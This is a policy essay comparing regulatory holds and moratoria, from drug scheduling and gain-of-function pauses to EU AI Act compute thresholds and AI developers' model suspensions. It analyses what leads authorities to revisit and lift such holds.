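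Better methods also reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the requirement falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A capability that takes 10²⁵ operations today would, in two years, take about 1.1 × 10²⁴ at the slowest rate and about 2.8 × 10²¹ at the fastest. The second figure is well below 10²³, the level above which the Commission usually treats a model that can generate language as general-purpose.

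*The Closing Window* therefore argues that governments would have to lower a compute threshold if developers could train catastrophically dangerous models below it. France and Germany want the EU to raise its threshold. Both positions can be reasonable because they assume different purposes. A threshold meant to identify the most advanced models has to rise as the leading developers use more compute, or it will catch many ordinary ones. But a model that could help a novice make a virus remains dangerous after better models appear. If the aim is to identify models that could help someone make a weapon, the threshold has to track a fixed level of ability, and so it has to fall as developers need less compute each year to reach that level.

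The Act defines high-impact capabilities in relative terms, which fits the first purpose and favours a higher threshold, but its list of duties fits the second purpose better. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), developers of models in the class must address risks including biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. A higher threshold would spare ordinary models, but the Commission would rely more on designation to catch small, dangerous ones. The Commission's decision to give the designation criteria lower priority is therefore hard to defend.

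The main argument for compute is that a developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test. It is also easy to calculate and gives a fairly definite answer. Capability tests come later and can be ambiguous. Anthropic ran many of them on Claude Opus 4 and still could not determine whether the model had crossed the company's threshold for biological weapons. A regulator that waited for a clear result before imposing duties might wait through several generations of models.

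This supports using compute to decide which models need closer attention, then testing those models' capabilities. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls compute a "very imperfect proxy" for risk and says it should not determine whether a risky activity may go ahead. The paper approves of the AI Act for mostly not using compute that way.

Mistakes also do less harm when a rule doesn't block release. In the earlier break-even example, a dangerous model would cause 100 units of harm a year. If the duties impose a burden of 0.5 units a year on a safe model and would prevent all the harm from a dangerous one, they are worthwhile when the chance that a model is dangerous is above about 0.5%. If they would prevent only half the harm, that chance must be above about 1%. A crude proxy can be good enough for deciding whether to impose such duties, though it would be a poor basis for a ban.

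Compliance costs weigh more heavily on smaller companies. A large developer can spread the expense of evaluations and security over many customers, and would probably pay for much of it anyway. A smaller company whose model has just crossed 10²⁵ floating-point operations of training compute may have to build its evaluation and security programs from scratch, even though the model is well behind the leaders. Such a company has the best grounds for rebutting the presumption, but it must carry out the duties while the Commission considers its case.

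## What decides whether a hold is revisited

The holds described so far have lasted anywhere from 11 days to 56 years. The table compares them as of early December 2026.

| Hold | Trigger | Who bears the burden of proof | Who funds the studies | Research during the hold | Expiry date | Duration | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marijuana, 1970 | Unfinished studies of dependence | Those who want release | The government at first, later nobody in particular | With special permission | None | 56 years so far | State-licensed medical marijuana moved to Schedule III, most of the rest still in Schedule I |
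| MDMA, 1985 | Growing use, and brain damage in rats from a related drug | Those who want release | A charity and its company | With special permission | On the emergency order only | 41 years so far, with a short gap | Permanent |
| Fentanyl-related class, 2018 | New versions appearing faster than the DEA could list them | Those who wanted to keep the order, until 2025 | The health department | With special permission | Yes, extended ten times | Almost 7½ years as a temporary order | Permanent |
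| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Possible hazards from new gene combinations | Researchers | NIH | Little until 1975, then under containment | None, but a review meeting within months | 7 months | Graded rules, later relaxed |
| Gain of function, 2014 | Laboratory accidents and the ferret experiments | Researchers | NIH | Exempted projects only | None | 3 years 2 months | Case-by-case review |
| Gain of function, 2025 | Oversight that the President considered too weak | Researchers | Nobody | Not in suspended projects | None | 18 months by mid-November 2026 | New policy written, projects still suspended |
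| Five beef hormones, 2003 | Evidence too weak to quantify the risk | Exporters in practice, the EU in a WTO case | The EU | Yes | None, but a duty to review | 23 years so far | Still in force |
| Genetically modified crop approvals, 1998 | No EU rules on labelling and tracing | Applicants | Applicants | Yes | None | 5 years 7 months | Approvals resumed |
| Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent safeguards, 2025 | Developers could not rule out help with biological weapons | The developer | Mostly the developer | Yes | None | No end on record | Similar safeguards on newer models |
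| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Strong hacking ability without adequate safeguards | Anthropic | Anthropic | By selected partners | None | 9 weeks | Similar model released with safeguards |
| Claude Fable 5 suspension, 2026 | A reported way around the safeguards | Anthropic | Anthropic and the US government | Yes | None | 18 days | Access restored |
| OpenAI's September training pause, 2026 | An agent incident during training | OpenAI | OpenAI | Tests of its defences | None | 11 days | Training resumed |
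| EU compute presumption, 2025 | Training compute above 10²⁵ operations | The developer | The developer | Yes | None | 16 months so far | No public rebuttal |

Even a long hold may burden most users little if it only adds safeguards to a product that stays on sale, whereas a complete halt is a heavy burden from the first day. An authority can review a hold without lifting it, as the DEA did each time it refused a petition to reschedule marijuana.

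Only two of these 13 holds had an expiry date. Both became permanent, but that doesn't show that expiry dates make holds permanent. The 13 are well-known cases rather than a random sample, and a hold often becomes well known by lasting a long time or causing a public fight. The DEA also issued temporary orders for three little-known substances, benzylfentanyl, thenylfentanyl and TFMPP, and released all three.

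Other researchers have had the same difficulty, and two studies chose their cases in ways that favour famous ones. Herzog and Parson studied only moratoria that took effect, attracted significant debate and had an adequate literature. RAND's *Oversight of emerging science and technology* uses ten cases chosen by asking people in the field and searching online.

### Risk, principle and bargaining

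Herzog and Parson compared twelve moratoria, seven from diplomacy and five from science and technology. They sorted the moratoria by purpose, which strongly affects how one can end.

A moratorium meant to manage risk gives people time to assess a danger and develop controls, and it ends when they have done enough of both. The recombinant DNA moratorium and the pause on virus research are the clearest examples. Herzog and Parson advise making the conditions for ending such a moratorium strict enough that outsiders will trust the decision to resume.

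A moratorium can also reflect a conflict of principle, in which opponents consider an activity wrong whatever its consequences. Studies can't end such a moratorium, because no result would answer the objection. The scientific committee of the International Whaling Commission repeatedly reported that people could hunt some species without risking extinction, but opponents criticized its methods or argued that nobody could enforce the catch limits. This kind of moratorium ends when one side wins or circumstances change. Opponents of dumping radioactive waste at sea eventually turned a moratorium into a full ban, although the risk assessments remained ambiguous. The dispute over fetal research eased when scientists found sources of stem cells other than embryos.

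States adopt a bargaining moratorium to keep one another from tempting actions that could wreck a negotiation, such as testing nuclear weapons during talks on a test ban. The moratorium ends when they reach an agreement, or it lasts so long that it becomes normal. When Herzog and Parson wrote, every nuclear-armed state except North Korea was still observing a moratorium on tests, although no treaty was in force.

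Seven of the twelve cases fit a single type. The other five were mixed, including the European halt on genetically modified crops. Herzog and Parson doubt that this halt reduced conflict by clarifying the risks, partly because opponents distrusted the scientists who assessed them. They suggest it may instead have exhausted both sides until they were willing to compromise.

The hormone ban was also a mixed case. The EU defended it as a response to risk, but the two sides settled the trade dispute with a bargain over beef quotas. The hold on marijuana probably reflected both concern about risk and disapproval, since the 1972 commission found little harm from occasional use but still wanted to discourage it.

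The classification depends on people's motives, which they may hide or change. An analyst who already knows how a moratorium ended may also infer its purpose from the ending. The classification is more useful at the start, when an authority can ask opponents whether any result would satisfy them. If none would, promising to wait for studies is misleading.

### Planned adaptation

Most rules have no arrangements for learning whether they still make sense. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, looked for US programmes that did. They assembled 32 federal initiatives for reviewing existing rules, most of them in health, safety and the environment, and applied two criteria:

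- The government had committed itself in advance to re-evaluating the policy from scratch.
- It made a systematic effort to produce new factual information for that re-evaluation.

More than half of the initiatives failed an earlier check because the researchers couldn't confirm that the reviews had happened or had changed anything substantial. Six were promises to review rules every two, three or five years. Of the rest, some changed rules without gathering new evidence, and others gathered evidence without changing rules. The highway safety agency, for example, published a series of studies on the effects of its past rules, but its staff knew of no case in which the agency had used them to adjust a rule.

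Only five programmes met both criteria. They covered air quality, aviation safety, drugs already on the market, human nutrition and animal nutrition.

The air-quality programme was the most developed. Congress required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its health standards for six common air pollutants every five years. EPA research staff summarize the science on a pollutant, and a committee of outside specialists checks the summary. Policy officials then consider whether to recommend a new standard.

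Congress also provided extra money for a ten-year research programme on particulate matter, the tiny particles in smoke and exhaust, aimed at the questions that the next reviews would have to answer. The EPA had first regulated all airborne particles together. After studies linked the smaller ones more strongly to illness, it changed the standard to cover particles under 10 micrometres across, and later added limits for those under 2.5.

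The EPA often missed its five-year deadline, and it began several reviews only after opponents sued and courts ordered it to. Even so, it completed reviews for all six pollutants and made some standards stricter and others looser. A legal duty that outsiders could enforce was useful even though the agency often met it late.

McCray and colleagues think a commitment to review also encourages research. Few people will fund research on a question the government considers closed, but a scheduled review gives funders a date by which the results could matter. This may partly explain why so few people ran rigorous trials of the marijuana plant.

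The survey shows that planned adaptation is possible, but not whether it leads to better decisions, because the researchers didn't compare outcomes with those of similar programmes that lacked it. None of the five programmes was a hold. Among the holds in the table, the recombinant DNA guidelines came closest to meeting both criteria, since NIH promised annual reviews and funded tests of the hazards. Trade law requires both research and review for the hormone ban, but the reviews appear to have stopped. The 2026 gain-of-function policy has a review date but no research programme to inform the review.

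Even good programmes can be weak on research. IRGC's *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2016), a conference report, calls the push to do research "often the weaker part" of adaptive systems, including the air-quality programme. Speakers at the conference said adaptive regulation has little support because companies that have adapted to a rule prefer to keep it, and regulators fear that revising a rule will make the original look unjustified.

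### Sunset clauses and mandatory reviews

A sunset clause gives a law an expiry date. Bar-Siman-Tov (2017), in *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation*, reports that most of the temporary Israeli laws he studied had expired, although critics often say that legislators renew such laws automatically. His findings also cast doubt on the theory that legislators use temporary laws to experiment and learn, so a law can expire without anyone finding out whether it worked.

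American states began passing sunset laws for government agencies in the 1970s. Archbridge Institute's *The economic effects of sunset laws* summarizes a study of about 60 years of state data, in which these laws were associated with a 27% rise in output per person within ten years. That effect is implausibly large for a review procedure, and the estimate shrinks when the researchers exclude states without a good comparison. The researchers more plausibly explain that the laws lose force because the first reviews removed the least useful programmes and agencies then learned how to survive reviews.

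The summary recommends making legislators vote for each renewal, so that the programme ends if they do nothing. The ten extensions for the fentanyl class suggest that a required vote makes legislators decide without necessarily making them look at evidence.

A mandatory review is milder, because the rule continues even if nobody does the review. British departments must generally review regulations with significant effects on business within five years. The Regulatory Policy Committee, which scrutinizes the evidence for British regulations, reported in *Is regulation working as intended* (2021) that departments completed 72% of these reviews on time between 2016 and 2018. In the following two years the figure fell below 40%, partly because of the pandemic.

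Outside pressure seems to help get reviews done. In March 2023 an environmental watchdog criticized the environment department, Defra, for a backlog of 56 reviews. Defra had published 64 by February 2025, according to the RPC's *Defra improves performance on Post Implementation Reviews, but other departments lag behind* (2025). The RPC then announced that it would publish a list of every overdue review. During 2025 the number of overdue reviews across government fell from more than 80 to 47.

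But the number of overdue reviews was still 47 in May 2026, according to RPC's *Progress stalls on post-implementation reviews* (2026), because new reviews had become overdue while departments worked on old ones. The energy department missed a deadline it had set in 2025, promised to finish by April 2026, and missed that deadline too. SMF, a think tank, notes that British departments face no penalty for skipping a review. It says Australian departments complete nearly all of their reviews on time because the prime minister gives the reviews high priority and officials know that late departments will be publicly named.

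These figures show whether reviews were on time, not how good they were, and most of the regulations were not holds. Still, they suggest that a hold may not be revisited on time if it relies only on a duty to review. The EU must change its compute threshold for AI models "when necessary", which is a vaguer requirement than the deadline British departments often miss.

### Six explanations and their exceptions

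**An expiry date** could explain why a hold is revisited. TFMPP fits this explanation, because the DEA released it as its temporary order ran out, but the fentanyl class doesn't. The health department could evaluate TFMPP as a single substance, but it couldn't evaluate a class of thousands, so each deadline arrived without an evaluation. In 2021, GAO listed letting the fentanyl order expire as an option, but Congress extended it. An expiry date forces a decision, and legislators without an evaluation will probably choose whatever seems safer.

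Completed studies can end a hold only if they address the condition for lifting it. Tests of *E. coli* K-12 helped end most controls on recombinant DNA. Marijuana stayed in Schedule I after the 1972 commission and the health department's reports because those studies mainly concerned harm, while removing it depended on medical use. New studies aren't always necessary. The EU resumed approving genetically modified crops after passing labelling laws.

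Some holds have a release condition stated in advance. The Berg letter stated one, and scientists met it within seven months. Robert Bonner's five-part test for marijuana was also explicit, but the plant never passed it. The US government lifted its controls on Claude Fable 5 after 18 days without having published any condition.

What the condition requires seems to matter more than how clearly it is written. Several holds ended because somebody built or repaired something, such as containment for recombinant DNA, better safeguards for a successor to Claude Mythos Preview, or OpenAI's defences during training. The holds on marijuana, MDMA, the hormones and Claude Opus 4 required proof about the substance or model itself, and they have lasted much longer or have no recorded end. People can usually tell when a laboratory or a piece of software is finished, but they may never be able to show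 that a small risk is absent.

The 2025 suspension of gain-of-function research is an exception. The condition for lifting it was a new policy, which officials could write themselves, but they took more than a year and the suspension continued afterwards. A condition that somebody can meet doesn't help much if the person responsible for meeting it loses nothing by being late.

Permission to do research does little to get a hold revisited unless somebody has the money and a reason to do the research. The polyoma tests suggest that permission matters, because a complete halt would have prevented them. But anyone may study the five beef hormones, and the EU's ban on them is 23 years old.

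**An organized party wants the hold lifted.** Molecular biologists wanted to resume their experiments and could do so within months, while nobody campaigns to release harmless fentanyl relatives that have no buyers. But NORML pursued its marijuana petition for almost 22 years and lost. It had lawyers and witnesses but not the controlled trials the DEA demanded, whereas the biologists could produce the evidence themselves.

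All five programmes that McCray and colleagues identified separate the people who assess the evidence from those who decide on the rule. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, became fully independent in 1975 after a controversy over cargo doors that failed in flight. It has since issued more than 10,000 safety recommendations across all forms of transport, and the authorities have adopted over 80% of them.

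Francis Young, the DEA's administrative law judge, had less success because the head of the agency rejected his recommendations on both MDMA and marijuana. An independent reviewer can expose a weak argument, but can't end a hold if the enforcer is free to ignore the advice. NIH, by contrast, funded recombinant DNA research, enforced the guidelines and decided when to relax them, and it relaxed them quickly.

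No single feature explains the outcomes, and 13 cases are too few to show which combination does, because six features that are each present or absent can combine in 64 ways. An authority may also be more willing to state a clear condition or set an early review when it already expects reassuring evidence, which could make these features look more effective than they are.

### Sunstein's objection and irreversible harm

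The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects to the reasoning behind many holds. In *Laws of Fear* (2005) he argues that a strong precautionary principle, which requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk, is paralysing because restrictions also create risks, so the principle rules out both the activity and the restriction. For example, keeping a new medicine off the market protects patients from side effects but leaves some to die of the disease.

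Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems to give guidance only because people overlook some of the risks. They notice dangers that are vivid or easy to recall, and they mind a loss more than a missed gain of the same size. In the case of the fentanyl class, for example, legislators could easily picture deaths from a new opioid, but hardly anyone could picture the patients who might benefit from a member of the class that works as an antidote.

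The objection is decisive against a rule that counts the risks on only one side. It doesn't rule out holds in general, since an authority can compare the harm from permitting something with the benefits lost by restricting it, as it would under the break-even rule. But it does give authorities a reason to estimate those lost benefits, which they did in few of the cases here.

The main argument for holds is that they can prevent irreversible harm. According to Herzog and Parson, a collective suspension makes sense when the possible harm is severe and poorly understood, existing controls are inadequate, and the activity is growing in a way that adds to the risk or makes it harder to manage. A single laboratory that stops work then achieves little, because the others continue. Sunstein himself accepts special caution about catastrophic or irreversible harm, provided that regulators also consider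 the downsides of that caution.

This defence weakens as a hold goes on without producing new information. Restriction can also do damage that is hard to reverse, as when therapists learning to use MDMA had to stop in 1985. Herzog and Parson point out that solar geoengineering and the warming it might limit could both be dangerous, so it is unclear which choice is the cautious one.

### Where AI differs

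Developers replace AI models faster than researchers can finish studying them, as the trial with 153 novices showed. Repeating such a trial on each generation of models would resemble the EPA's air-quality programme, which reviews the science on a pollutant rather than on a single factory that emits it. But the EPA's five-year cycle would be far too slow for AI models.

The developer often has a conflict of interest because it imposes the hold, runs the tests and decides when to lift it. The biologists of 1974 had a similar conflict, though a public funder soon took over their rules. Herzog and Parson explain that insiders may support a moratorium because they share the public's concerns, but also to keep control and avoid heavier restrictions from outside. They argue that the rules of the first moratorium on H5N1 research favoured the researchers so much that outsiders became more worried.

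AI companies could face the same reaction if they restart on evidence that nobody else has checked. The advantage of a self-imposed hold is that the company can act within hours and already has the data. Giving an outside reviewer the power to delay the restart would keep much of that speed and make the decision easier to trust.

NIH could enforce its recombinant DNA guidelines by withholding grants, but no comparable funder controls AI development. When one AI company pauses, its competitors can continue, so the hold prevents less harm and the company has a reason to keep it short. A hold can still be worthwhile if it gives defenders a head start, as with Claude Mythos Preview, or if the harmful behavior comes from the company's own model.

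Once a company publishes a model's weights, or a thief copies them, nobody can recall every copy. A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5, although it can't undo an attack that has already happened. The argument for waiting is therefore much stronger before publishing weights than before offering the same model through a service the company can shut off. A hold on publication doesn't prevent theft, so the company has to secure the weights while it waits.
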